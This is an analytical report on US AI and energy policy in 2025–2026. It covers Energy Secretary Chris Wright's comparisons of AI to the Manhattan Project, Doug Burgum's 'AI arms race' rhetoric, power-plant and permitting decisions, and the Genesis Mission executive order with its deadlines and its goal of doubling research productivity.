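The news from Texas two weeks later was better for the project. On 19 November, after two months without approving any gas plants for data centres, the state issued a permit for 620 gas engines, with a capacity of about 2.6 gigawatts, to power the Shackelford County site. *Texas Clears the Way…* (Thomas, 2026) reported that the earlier permit had covered less than half of what the campus needs. Construction there was well under way, but Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect, had campaigned on pausing all data centre permits until the state had new safeguards. Trump had promised in January 2025 to make building as easy as possible, but by the end of 2026 much of that was up to governors, utilities and county voters.

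## The Energy Department's "second Manhattan Project"

Energy Secretary Chris Wright began comparing AI to the Manhattan Project five weeks after the Stargate announcement, where nobody had made the comparison. Wright had run Liberty Energy, which does fracking for oil and gas producers, before the Senate confirmed him on 3 February 2025. By the end of that month, he had called AI the next, the second and the new Manhattan Project on visits to three national laboratories. He repeated the comparison on and off for the rest of the year, usually to argue that the United States needed more electricity.

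### Los Alamos, Sandia and Oak Ridge

On 24 February Wright spoke to reporters outside the former Los Alamos home of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the bomb laboratory. He called the Manhattan Project a "moonshot" that had come together in two and a half years. "AI is the next Manhattan Project," he said, and coming second would be "equally harrowing". Laskey reports in *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As ‘The Next Manhattan Project’* that Wright said it was hard to overstate what AI would mean for defence, economics and science, and called AI "a very powerful new tool".

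The next day, in Albuquerque to visit Sandia National Laboratories, he spoke of "a second Manhattan Project coming". He said AI would change medical research and the way countries develop weapons (Grover, 2025). He said the United States had to win "this war", then corrected himself to "this competition". He told reporters that winning would take reliable, affordable electricity and the infrastructure to move it. The Durango Herald reported that he blamed overly burdensome regulation for some of the slow progress of nuclear power.

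During the New Mexico visit, Wright also published an article in the Albuquerque Journal and an official statement. In the article, *New Mexico’s National Labs Will Play an Essential Role in Unleashing American* (Wright, 2025), he retold the story of the bomb and wrote that the country was "once again calling on its brightest minds". He was writing about nuclear weapons, nuclear power and cheaper energy, and did not mention AI. In the official statement, *Secretary Wright Emphasizes Importance of AI Leadership, Nuclear Modernization in Visit to* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2025), he used almost the same sentence, but now the country was calling on brilliant minds "to win the next race: AI". He also credited both laboratories with a part in the Manhattan Project, although his own article dates Sandia to 1949.

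Energy Secretary Wright made his fullest remarks at Oak Ridge on 28 February, with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, beside him. He told a news conference that AI was "hitting critical mass" and would "change our world in the next several years", according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*. WPLN, a public radio station in Nashville, quoted him as saying "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2" and warning that the country would lose it without "bold moves" in innovation and construction. In a written statement in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025), he said America would win the AI race, "but first, we must unleash our energy dominance".

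The occasion was a "1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session" hosted by OpenAI and nine national laboratories. For one day, more than 1,000 scientists tested leading AI models on research tasks, judged the responses and helped the developers improve future systems. Oak Ridge National Laboratory also lists Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, as a participant. The event was useful to both sides, but it was a trial of commercial products, and the scientists then returned to their usual work.

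Brockman called scientific research "one of the most promising applications of AI" and thanked Wright. In January, Altman had thanked Trump for making it possible to build AGI in America, but Brockman did not mention AGI in his statement. Two Tennessee Republicans, Senator Bill Hagerty and Representative Chuck Fleischmann, also spoke. Fleischmann, who chairs the House subcommittee that writes the Energy Department's budget, promised to help Wright "win the AI Arms Race" but did not propose any money for it.

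### The phrase after Oak Ridge

Wright also made the comparison in a video on X, saying the country had to win the AI race as it had won the original one. "This is Manhattan Project 2," he added. Daily Kos' *Energy secretary ominously brags that AI is Manhattan Project 2* quoted the line mockingly. The department's X account said that AI was the next Manhattan Project "and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN".

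On 15 July 2025 Wright posted that "The AI race is the second Manhattan project". Trump was in Pittsburgh that day to announce $92 billion of data centre and energy investments by 20 companies, including Google and the investment firm Blackstone, according to The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary*. The investments were privately funded, as Stargate's were.

Wright explained his reasons at greatest length on 5 September 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation With U.S. Secretary of Energy Chris Wright* (2025). Energy Connects' *Secretary Wright* records an October interview in which he was asked about the difficulties of international partnership in "the Manhattan Project II". He replied that America and its allies should together keep a large lead in AI, then turned to the need for new electricity. In November he presented the Genesis Mission as a successor to the Manhattan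 Project and Apollo, in the launch announcement published by NETL, one of the department's laboratories.

He seems to have used the phrase less in 2026. In May he spoke for half an hour about AI, electricity and Genesis at the AI+ Expo in Washington, and neither of two published accounts of the session includes the comparison. By then other people were using it. In a letter of 17 April 2026, released by the Office of Rep. Wittman (2026), members of Congress told Wright that Genesis "goes well beyond the Manhattan Project and Apollo missions".

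### Burgum's arms race

Interior Secretary Doug Burgum preferred to talk about an arms race, and he started earlier than Wright. Burgum manages federal land and leads the National Energy Dominance Council, which Trump set up to promote energy production. At his confirmation hearing on 16 January 2025, five days before the Stargate announcement, he told senators, "Without baseload we're going to lose the AI arms race to China." Baseload means power from plants that can run around the clock. Brown, McDermott and Dura (2025), in *Trump’s interior secretary pick Doug Burgum says U.S. needs to make more*, reported that he wanted more of it from coal.

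In April, Burgum said that the real existential threats were "perhaps around getting a nuclear weapon or losing the AI arms race" rather than a degree of warming by 2100, according to the Washington Examiner's *Losing AI race to China is a bigger threat than global warming*. In May he granted that the United States was ahead in technology but said that "China is winning on electricity", The Washington Times (2025) reported. He went further in September at a gas industry conference in Italy, with Wright also on the programme, saying "What's going to save the planet is winning the AI arms race."

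For *Burgum*, Schonhardt and Hiar (2025) asked the Interior Department how a technology race could threaten people's existence. Spokeswoman Aubrie Spady did not answer the question, but wrote that anyone who could not see the importance of winning "probably shouldn't be reporting on this issue".

The Manhattan Project ended when the bomb worked, whereas Burgum's arms race would go on for as long as both sides kept building. His phrase therefore better suits a permanent expansion of the power supply. Wright also argued for open-ended growth when he didn't invoke the Manhattan Project. In March 2025 at CERAWeek, the oil and gas industry's annual conference in Houston, he said that demand for intelligence was unlimited and that demand for energy would therefore be unlimited too (U.S. Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Delivers Keynote Remarks at CERAWeek 2025*, 2025).

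### The parts of the comparison

Wright compared China to wartime Germany. He asked his audience at the Council on Foreign Relations to imagine a world in which Germany had got the bomb first. If China got "meaningfully ahead" in AI, he said, the United States would "become the secondary nation of the planet". He did not say how large a lead would count as meaningful. Unlike possession of an atomic bomb, a lead in AI is a matter of degree, and it can change hands every few months. Wright also gave little evidence about China. At Oak Ridge he said that it had "huge resources" and was "massively focused" on AI, which is true but does not show that China had a programme to match the one he was calling for. He did not address the objection that racing might itself be dangerous.

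Wright treats electricity as the scarce input for AI, as enriched uranium or plutonium was for the bomb in 1942. He told the Council that America already had the companies, technology, scientists and private capital, and that only a failure to build power plants could stop it from leading. The original Manhattan Project also needed electricity, and the Army chose Oak Ridge partly because the Tennessee Valley had power to spare. But that electricity was a means of making the bomb's fuel, and the hard part was still the physics and engineering. Wright was describing a project whose hard part private companies had already solved or soon would.

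That leaves the laboratories with an awkward role. The introduction to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) cites their part in "the birth of the atomic age and the Manhattan Project". Poneman (2024), a former deputy energy secretary, made a more careful case before Trump's election in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*. He thought that the analogy between AI and atomic fission "breaks down rather quickly" and that the Manhattan Project therefore couldn't simply be copied, but that some of the institutions left over from it could help with AI. This is easier to defend than Wright's version, because no national laboratory built the models that its scientists tried out at the jam session, whereas Los Alamos did design the bomb.

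Wright sees government itself as the obstacle. At Oak Ridge he said that Washington had to help industry "run fast and hard, not put barriers in the way". At CERAWeek he looked forward to what would happen "if we can get out of the way". The original Manhattan Project was nearly the opposite, since the Army chose the sites, hired the contractors and paid for everything. If deregulation is the remedy, the shale boom is probably the better precedent. Wright made his career in it, and he told the Council that nobody had planned the result.

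The prize is the vaguest part. Wright spoke constantly of winning but never described a finish line.

### What AI would do, and by when

Wright came closest to giving a date for AI as a whole at Oak Ridge, when he spoke of the "next several years." Taken literally, the phrase means the late 2020s, but almost any new technology changes the world somewhat in that time.

He made more definite predictions about particular fields, though he seldom said when they would come true. At CERAWeek he said that AI combined with quantum computing was likely to produce "simply breathtaking results" in drug discovery. He also expected its effects on defence, "both offensive and defensive", to be transformative and argued that this made it necessary to lead, but he did not name a drug, disease or weapon.

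Fusion, which generates power by joining light atoms as the sun does, was the exception. Wright had gone to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study it. At CERAWeek he said advances were "likely to be demonstrated during this administration". In September 2025 he said the commercial path to fusion would be known by the end of Trump's term, and that fusion could deliver electricity in eight years and almost certainly within 15, according to Transport Topics' *Fusion Energy Could Deliver Power in 8 Years, DOE Chief Says*. He told the BBC that AI would enable people to harness fusion within five years. Rowlatt noted in *US energy chief tells BBC nuclear fusion will soon power the world* that most scientists think commercial fusion plants are still a long way off.

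In December Wright told Time magazine that "AI is going to help bring us fusion" and that fusion would in turn help to bring AI. Fox News (2025), which reported on the interview, also quoted him as calling AI the administration's "No. 1 scientific priority". By his own timeline, however, fusion could not power a data centre until four years after Trump leaves office.

Wright did not name AGI or superintelligence, or give a date for either, in any of these speeches, interviews and posts. His description of AI as something that helps people hardly changed. In September 2025 he hoped it would be a "leveler" that did the mathematics for people who were curious but not good with numbers. In May 2026 he admitted that AI would be disruptive but expected the benefits to be "massively larger", as The National's *AI will be 'disruptive' but promises larger positives, US energy secretary says* (2026)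 reported. At the same event he said that AI "supercharges humans" and "does not replace you", according to NVIDIA's *Powering the Next American Century*.

Wright's description of AI as a tool for making people more productive is hard to reconcile with expecting AGI in OpenAI's sense, which would outperform people at most economically valuable work. His "Manhattan Project" therefore seems to refer to the scale of the effort, as in the draft order of July 2024, rather than a plan to build a particular machine. Yet the consequence he described, the United States falling to second place in the world, is close to what Aschenbrenner expected from superintelligence. Wright never explained how a productivity tool would lead to this, beyond saying that it would transform defence.

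### What officials did in its name

The department began by offering its land. In April 2025 it listed 16 of its sites that could host data centres and the power plants to run them, and in July it picked four to start with: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Progress after that was slow enough that the department's *What is Super Intelligence? (SI)* still describes "plans to partner" with private developers. (Super Intelligence has been the administration's official name for all AI since September 2026 and does not imply any particular level of ability.) The most concrete result is OpenAI's lease in Pike County, Ohio, at a site that was on the list of 16 but not among the four. The first computers there are still two years away.

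Keeping old power plants open was quicker than building new ones. The energy secretary can order a plant to stay in operation in an emergency, and in May 2025 Wright used this power to keep open a Michigan coal plant that was due to close within days. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that he was using emergency powers to prevent coal closures and speeding up permits for new plants, citing AI as a reason. Burgum's department had introduced an emergency permitting procedure in April that limited decisions to 28 days for projects that had typically waited years. The procedure covered fossil fuels and mining but left out wind and solar.

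The department launched the Speed to Power initiative to accelerate large transmission and generation projects. Wright also wanted to use AI for the studies that a grid operator must complete before it connects a new plant. These studies take years, and he said in May 2026 that AI would cut them to "weeks or hours". He expected to have results to show after 12 months in areas including grid connection, fusion and new materials.

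The larger problem, energy permitting, requires action by Congress. In October 2026, former officials from the Obama, Biden and Trump administrations warned that the country could lose a technological and industrial race with China unless Congress passed a sweeping law on energy permits. Political Wire's *U.S. Risks Losing Tech Race Without Energy Push* (2026), quoting The Wall Street Journal, describes lengthy delays in building transmission lines. Wright had called the permitting change urgent, but people from his own side were still asking for it twenty months after he announced the second Manhattan Project.

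Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power in May 2025. One set a goal of getting three test reactors to criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, by 4 July 2026. Another directed the department to use reactors at its sites to power AI data centres. Wright repeated the July promise two months before the deadline. But he had told the Council that small reactors were probably five or six years away from supplying the grid, so even if the test reactors succeeded in July, data centres would not have had grid power from small reactors until about 2030.

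Some of the nuclear work around Oak Ridge had begun before Wright arrived. In 2024, under Biden, the department said it would hand over 920 acres to the French-owned company Orano for a uranium enrichment plant, which Orano hoped to finish by 2030. WPLN reported in its story on Wright's visit that Kairos Power had already broken ground on an experimental reactor at a former Manhattan Project site.

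The laboratories had also started making agreements with AI companies earlier. Los Alamos already had a partnership with OpenAI when Wright first visited. The most substantial later agreement is with Nvidia, which is building two supercomputers with the department at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. In May 2026 engineers were installing Equinox, with 10,000 Nvidia processors, while Solstice, with 100,000, was still to come. By then most of this work had moved under the Genesis Mission.

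The department was shrinking while it took on these tasks. Wright conceded to the House Science Committee in June 2026 that it might have fewer employees than 18 months earlier, but said their output had risen dramatically (Zhang 2026, *Energy Secretary Takes Heat in First House Science Hearing*).

### Whether the comparison served an older energy policy

Critics suspected that AI was just a new reason for Wright to pursue what he already wanted, and a good deal of evidence supports this. He had denied in 2023 that there was a climate crisis, and he came to office wanting more gas and nuclear power. His article of 24 February 2025 used the Manhattan Project to promote energy without using AI as a reason. At CERAWeek he defended natural gas at length before ending with "a few words about AI". At Oak Ridge he said that the country needed much more electricity "not just for AI" but also to bring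 manufacturing home.

The administration's decisions to block clean energy are stronger evidence of its priorities than Wright's statements. Government statisticians found that wind, solar and batteries made up more than 80 percent of new generation in 2024. These would have been the easiest plants to add if power for AI were the overriding aim. Instead, the administration halted construction of Revolution Wind, a wind farm off Rhode Island that was 80 percent complete. It also cancelled more than 300 clean-energy grants, and a court ruled in April 2026 that some of the cancellations were unlawful. Wright denied that politics played any part in the grant decisions. Jesse Jenkins, an energy modeller at Princeton, told Schonhardt and Hiar that blocking clean energy was "the single biggest threat" to America's ability to shape AI's future.

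Wright answered that a grid needs firm capacity, meaning plants that can run whenever operators call on them. He told the Council that when he took office, utilities planned to close about 100 gigawatts of such plants over five years and build 22, a net loss of 78. He thought staying ahead of China in AI required a gain of at least 100 gigawatts, about 80 times the planned power of Stargate's Abilene campus. Cancelling every closure would cover about 100 gigawatts of the 178-gigawatt gap, which helps explain why an official who cared about AI might begin with old coal plants.

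He also argued against wind and solar in particular. On the very cold day of Trump's inauguration, wind, solar and batteries together supplied less than 3 percent of peak demand on the grid that serves Washington and 65 million people around it. He said all the batteries in the country, including those in electric cars, could store only five minutes of the grid's output, while a cold spell can last for days.

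These are serious points, but they don't fully support his conclusion. The 3 percent partly reflects how few wind and solar plants that grid had. Data centres can also cut their power use at peak times, as OpenAI has agreed to do at its planned Georgia campus. A data centre that does this can benefit from a wind farm even if the farm is idle on the coldest evening of the year. New gas plants face delays, because turbine manufacturers had a backlog of several years by September 2025. Eric Gimon, of the think tank Energy Innovation, said that anyone whose priority was speed should build clean power, because it was the fastest to deploy.

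Some of Wright's critics did not want him to give up fossil fuels. Neil Chatterjee, a Republican who once chaired the federal energy regulator, said the left had to accept that the country could not win the AI race without fossil fuels, and the right had to accept that they would not be enough and that the country would need "every available electron".

Wright had business interests in several kinds of energy before he took office. Heatmap News' *Transcript* (2026) notes that he had sat on the board of the nuclear company Oklo and led Liberty's investment in Fervo, which drills for geothermal heat. He sold his energy holdings when he took office. He was also largely right that power was constraining American AI. Stargate's developers were building their own gas plants because utilities could not connect them in time, and the former officials who called for a permitting law included Democrats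 with no stake in his policies. But the choice of which power sources to build owed more to what Wright and the President already believed.

He was wrong that nothing else stood in the way, because Stargate also needed lenders and, increasingly, the consent of neighbours worried about their electricity bills. The White House responded in 2026 with a pledge that big technology companies would cover AI's power costs, which Burgum defended on Fox. Wright also sought public support, which General Groves had not needed because he built his plants in secret. At the end of June, Wright told a conference held by Amazon's cloud business that there was "nothing wrong" with people who criticised data centres. *US Energy Secretary says 'there's nothing wrong' with data centre critics* (Combs, 2026) reports that he hoped to win their "hearts and minds".

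## What the Genesis Mission order says

On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14363, which created the Genesis Mission. The order directs the Department of Energy to build a shared system of computers, data, AI models and automated laboratories, and to use it on problems such as fusion energy and critical materials. Wright had been comparing AI to the Manhattan Project in speeches since February, usually to argue for more power plants, and the order applied the comparison to science.

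The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), is five pages long and has seven sections. The Manhattan Project appears once, in the first section.

### The Manhattan Project sentence

Section 1 explains the order's purpose and gives no instructions. Trump says that America is in "a race for global technology dominance" in AI and mentions some of the steps he has taken to win it. He says the country's problems call for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", which he credits with helping to win World War II and laying a foundation for the Department of Energy and its laboratories.

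Trump therefore compared the two efforts only in urgency and ambition, not in cost, staff or secrecy. Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data* instead applied the phrase to the race for AI dominance. That is a stronger claim, because a race like the one for the bomb suggests that a decisive weapon will result. But the purpose Trump gave, in the order's next paragraph, was "a new age of AI-accelerated innovation and discovery".

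The order does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Trump calls AI "an important frontier of scientific discovery and economic growth", and the most advanced systems he asks for are AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. He gives no date by which AI will reach any particular level, and none of his instructions depend on AGI being near.

Section 2 makes the energy secretary responsible for carrying out the mission within the department and allows him to choose a senior political appointee to run it day to day. Wright chose Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, who had previously directed IBM's research division. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies.

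### How the platform would work

In section 3, Trump orders the energy secretary to set up the American Science and Security Platform. It is to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers with secure cloud computing, federal and private datasets, and robotic laboratories. It also includes scientific foundation models, large AI models that learn from a broad body of data and that researchers can adapt to many tasks.

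The government owns what Trump calls the world's largest collection of scientific datasets. Researchers would use these to train the models, and agents would use the models to propose and test hypotheses. Automated laboratories would then run the experiments. Finally, the results would become new training data, so that the next round starts from a better model. The order only implies this step, but the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) calls the platform "closed-loop", and Gil made the loop central to the mission. In *Testimony of the Honorable Dr. Darío Gil* (2025), prepared for a House committee on 10 December, he promised loops that would link computers with physical experiments, "getting better and faster with each loop".

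The search for substitutes for critical minerals shows how this might work. It is one of 26 problems that the Department of Energy listed under the order in *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*. A laboratory might, for example, want a strong magnet for electric motors that contains no rare-earth metals, most of which come from China.

1. Researchers collect the department's existing records on minerals and materials, put them into a consistent format, and train a model to predict a material's properties from its composition and structure.
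2. An agent uses the model to propose thousands of new compositions. It simulates the better ones on a supercomputer and discards those that look weak, unstable or too expensive.
3. A robotic laboratory makes the most promising candidates and measures how magnetic they are.
4. The measurements go back into the training data, and the agent picks the next batch.

The failed magnets are useful too. Scientists rarely publish failed experiments, so a model trained only on published papers gets few examples of what does not work.

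Parts of this loop existed before the order. One laboratory robot carried out 688 experiments in eight days, more than a typical doctoral student would run in four years, according to *The Genesis Mission*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Gil told the House committee that the department already had workflows in which a scientist asks a question and the software books time on a supercomputer, analyses the results and starts an experiment, as FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals* reported.

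The loop works best where a robot can make a sample quickly and measure it clearly. Some of the order's priorities don't fit that description well. Kathryn Kelley, who heads a coalition of more than 100 university computing centres, pointed out that data are limited in areas such as advanced nuclear research. Even after a new magnet is discovered, much work remains before it can be used in a motor. In its own list, the department describes the gap between a discovery and a commercial product as the biggest challenge in industrial manufacturing. If finding a material takes two years and getting it into a factory takes eight, instant discovery would shorten the process by only a fifth.

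### Deadlines and conditions

Trump gave the energy secretary a series of deadlines, counted from the day he signed.

| Time allowed | Date | Task for the energy secretary |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 science and technology challenges of national importance |
| 90 days | 22 February 2026 | Identify the computing, storage and networking resources available, including those of industry partners |
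| 120 days | 24 March 2026 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add data from other agencies, universities and companies |
| 240 days | 22 July 2026 | Review the robotic laboratories and production facilities that could run experiments under AI direction |
| 270 days | 21 August 2026 | Seek to demonstrate an "initial operating capability" of the platform on at least one challenge |
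| 1 year | 24 November 2026, then every year | Report to the President on the platform, its users, its partnerships and its scientific results |

The challenges had to cover six fields: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear fission and fusion, quantum information science, and semiconductors. Kratsios then had 30 days to work with other agencies on a longer list, which the secretary must review every year.

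For the first 240 days, the department had to produce only lists, plans and reviews. The August deadline was the first that called for a working system, but the secretary only had to "seek to demonstrate" the platform, "subject to available appropriations" (money that Congress has already voted for the purpose), and Trump did not define an initial operating capability. Wright could have met this deadline with a serious attempt that failed. News reports tended to omit the qualification. *US AI Ambitions Degraded If DOGE Science, Tech Cuts Allowed To Stand* (Belanger, 2025), originally an Ars Technica article, described Trump as "demanding" that Wright demonstrate the platform within 270 days.

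The phrase "subject to available appropriations" appears six times in the order, and section 7 applies the same condition to the entire order. Many executive orders include such language because a president cannot spend money that Congress has not provided. In this order, the condition also applies specifically to the fellowships, the prize competitions and other agencies' use of the platform. The order commits no funding, as McKenzie (2025) noted in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* the day after it was issued. White House officials told reporters that the tax and spending law of July 2025 had already given the Energy Department money for it.

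Section 5 covers the companies and universities that would join. The secretary must write standard agreements for sharing data and models, settle who owns an invention from an AI-directed experiment, and vet everyone who asks for access. These rules may matter more than the opening section to a company deciding whether to take part.

### What officials said at the launch

Officials invoked both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program on the same day. Of the two, Trump's order mentions only the Manhattan Project, while the White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) mentions only Apollo, describing the mission as "inspired by the legacy of the Apollo Program". Wright mentioned both in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), saying that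 throughout history, "from the Manhattan Project to the Apollo mission", the nation's best minds had "answered the call", and that the country was now calling on them again.

Wright told reporters that the mission's aim was to "pivot" private companies' existing AI tools from language, business and consumer services to science and engineering, according to Newswav's *Trump orders moonshot-like Genesis Mission*. This is a sensible description of the order, but like his earlier speeches, it assumes that private companies have already done the hardest part. He also said the mission would make the electricity grid more efficient and help reverse price rises that had left Americans "infuriated".

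Kratsios preferred to compare Genesis to Apollo, telling Fox News that it was the "largest marshaling of the federal government's scientific apparatus since the Apollo Project". He did not say how he measured this, and no budget figure could confirm it because the order redirects computers, data and laboratories that the government already had. The Associated Press report *Trump orders ‘Genesis Mission’ for AI companies to work on scientific breakthroughs* (Beaumont, 2025) presented the claim alongside the administration's cuts of billions of dollars in research funding, through which thousands of scientists had lost their jobs or grants.

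Kratsios said the mission would "shorten discovery timelines from years to days or even hours", according to Washington Examiner's *Trump’s moonshot*. The White House fact sheet was more cautious, stating that research that once took years could take "weeks or months". Neither specified which research. Officials who briefed reporters before the signing did not mention medical advances as an aim, according to Beaumont, but Kratsios put medicine first among the breakthroughs he promised in his written statement.

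Gil described the platform as "a scientific instrument for the ages" and "an engine for discovery that doubles R&D productivity". Two weeks later he told Congress that he and his colleagues saw it as their generation's "Manhattan or Apollo-scale" project. He called China "our only peer competitor and adversary" and warned that the biggest danger was moving too slowly.

His emphasis was different in the journal Science the day after the launch, where he and Kathryn Moler, a Stanford physicist, argued that scientists who use AI must make their data, methods and code available for public scrutiny. That openness contrasts with the secrecy General Groves imposed on the Manhattan Project. The order is an attempt to accommodate both approaches, promising researchers wide access but also requiring "the highest standards of vetting" and compliance with classification rules. CSIS noted that models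 trained on sensitive federal data could leak information with military uses, and that Trump had acknowledged the tension without saying how to manage it.

### Doubling research productivity in a decade

The mission's best-known goal, doubling the "productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade", comes from the Energy Department's launch announcement, not the order. In the order, Trump promises only to "multiply the return on taxpayer investment" in research. The White House fact sheet has a weaker version of the goal, in which the administration intends to "dramatically expand" the productivity and impact of federal research over a decade.

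Doubling in ten years means growing by about 7.2% a year. How hard that would be depends on what happens to research productivity without the mission. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), the best-known study of the question, defines research productivity as the flow of new ideas divided by the number of researchers. Ideas can't be counted directly, so for the whole economy the paper uses the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra workers and equipment do not explain. It estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers.

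By this measure, American research productivity fell by an average of 5.3% a year between 1930 and 2015, or by half about every 13 years. The economy kept growing because the country kept adding researchers. Research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s, while productivity fell by a factor of 41. The number of transistors on a computer chip, for example, kept doubling every two years, but by 2014 that took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

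If that decline continued for another ten years, research productivity would drop to about 59% of its present level. To double the present level by then, AI would have to make researchers about 3.4 times as productive as they would otherwise be. Officials might have meant the easier goal of doubling what productivity would have been without AI, which would put it only about 18% above today's level. They did not make clear in any of the launch statements which they meant.

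The administration used a version of the same finding to justify the mission. The fact sheet claims that scientific progress "has stalled" since the 1990s despite soaring budgets, and Kratsios told reporters that it now took more researchers to get the same output. Bloom and colleagues' findings support Kratsios's point but not the claim that progress stalled. In most of their cases, progress continued at a fairly steady rate but took more research effort. Their figures also show that research productivity began declining decades before the 1990s and rose slightly between the 1980s and the 1990s.

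Some economists doubt that these measures capture what research achieves. For example, corn yields don't reflect the benefit of a crop that needs less pesticide. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, accepts this objection but thinks it is too small to reverse the conclusion. The share of corn research aimed at higher yields would have had to fall by 83% to 95% for the research to be as productive as it was around 1970, which Clancy finds hard to believe.

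Bloom and colleagues' measure at least shows what success would look like. They put average total factor productivity growth at about 1.5% a year. If the country kept its research effort constant and doubled its research productivity, growth would rise to about 3%. A change of this size would show up in the national statistics, though probably years late, and economists would argue about how much of it AI had caused.

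At the December hearing, Gil proposed other measures, which Zhang (2025) lists in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* as the department's AI computing capacity, the size and quality of its datasets, the problem-solving ability of its models, and whether scientists adopt them. These are reasonable ways to manage the project, but most measure what goes into research, and the department could do well on all four without anyone discovering more. The annual report to the President must cover "measurable scientific advances", which is closer to the goal, but it must also cover publications, which AI makes much easier to produce. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues count publications as research effort and look at how many years of life each one saves. By that standard, many more papers with no improvement in health would mean lower research productivity.

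The goal also covers research far beyond the department. Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Gil was still applying it to the whole of "America's trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine". According to Gil, the private sector carries out nearly 70% of that research. If companies' productivity stayed the same, everyone else would have to become more than four times as productive to double the total. The department's Office of Science, with a budget of about $8 billion, accounts for less than 1% of the trillion dollars. The mission could therefore succeed completely inside the national laboratories and barely change the national figure, unless companies and universities adopted its methods or were making similar gains of their own.

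Gil was more optimistic, telling the committee that AI models were already speeding up some work by factors of 100, 1,000 or even 10,000 compared with traditional systems. If calculation takes up half of a project, however, even a 10,000-fold speedup only cuts the project's length in half, because the experiments, purchasing and paperwork go on at their old speed. To double the productivity of research as a whole, AI would have to save about half of all the work that researchers do. Agents that can also write code, read the literature and direct robots may well be able to do this, and that possibility is a better reason to take the goal seriously than the speed of any one simulation.

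The Institute for Progress, a think tank that supports the mission, wanted more specific targets. Its paper *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* urged the department to concentrate on fewer than 26 challenges and to state results that Congress could check. It praised the nuclear power challenge, in which the department aims to deliver reactors at least twice as fast and cut their operating costs by more than half.

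### How analysts read the order

Many of the first reactions were favourable. *Trump signs executive order for AI-powered Genesis Mission for scientific research* quotes Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy institute, who said Genesis gave the country "a credible way to modernize its own scientific engine" while China was applying AI to materials science and biology. Michael Biercuk heads the quantum technology company Q-CTRL, which works in one of the order's six priority fields. He said the mission's ambition recalled the Moon landings and the Manhattan Project.

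The basic idea had support in both parties. Hendrix pointed out that Genesis resembled FASST, a Biden-era plan that would also have connected the national laboratories' supercomputers and data but never got past the planning stage. At the December hearing Deborah Ross, a Democrat from North Carolina, was enthusiastic about the mission. She also said that the administration had cancelled billions of dollars in grants, "fired world-class scientists" and proposed a 7% cut to the Office of Science, the part of the department that Genesis most depends on.

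Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser, made this criticism more sharply. She told Belanger that the order was "a Band-Aid on a giant gash" and would fail unless the administration repaired the damage. She said officials had let valuable datasets decay or disappear, and some universities had admitted fewer graduate students or none. Kelley called the order "a step in the right direction" but said laboratories and universities still had uncertain funding and unstable staffing. Chris Glass, who studies student migration at Boston College, asked where the talent would come from, since the administration had recently imposed a $100,000 payment for some skilled workers' visas.

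Many of these cuts fell on universities and on agencies such as the National Science Foundation, so they would not necessarily stop the Energy Department from building its platform. They are a bigger problem for the goal of doubling the productivity of American science, which includes the universities and needs the people they train. Bloom and colleagues mention falling public spending on basic research, as a share of the economy, as a possible reason for the decline in research productivity. If they are right, the administration was adding to the problem it created Genesis to solve.

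Paul Josephson, a historian of science at Colby College, rejected the whole approach. He told Belanger that the White House was asking scientists to say what they would discover, and how much, within three years, and that this was "not anything like how science works". The order does not contain a three-year deadline or a quota of discoveries. Josephson's other criticisms were better supported. He called the order "a hope without funding" and objected to politicians choosing the fields in advance. Climate science is not among the six fields Trump named, although it has a great deal of data and AI has already improved weather forecasting.

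CSIS took a position between the two camps. It thought the ambition was justified and the timing good, because scientists were already adopting AI tools in large numbers. But it doubted that the department could compete with technology companies for specialists. It also expected data sharing to be difficult, since the department's laboratories run on different networks and universities usually keep the results of their own research. Sharing the data would take legal agreements, security procedures and trust, which a president cannot create by order. And because Trump had provided no new money, CSIS warned that the platform would have to take computers and funds from existing research, which would hurt some of the scientists it was meant to help.

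## What the Genesis Mission had done after a year

By November 2026, a year after Trump's order, the Energy Department had demonstrated an early version of the platform and selected almost 300 research projects to use it. A few national laboratories had reported results. But Congress had not agreed on a 2027 budget for the mission, and Darío Gil, who runs it, was disputing reports that he had paid for it with money meant for other research.

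### The order's deadlines

Wright had until 23 January 2026 to list at least 20 challenges. The department published 26 on 12 February, 20 days after the deadline (Zhang 2026, *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*). The order did not require the list to be public, so Wright may have finished it on time.

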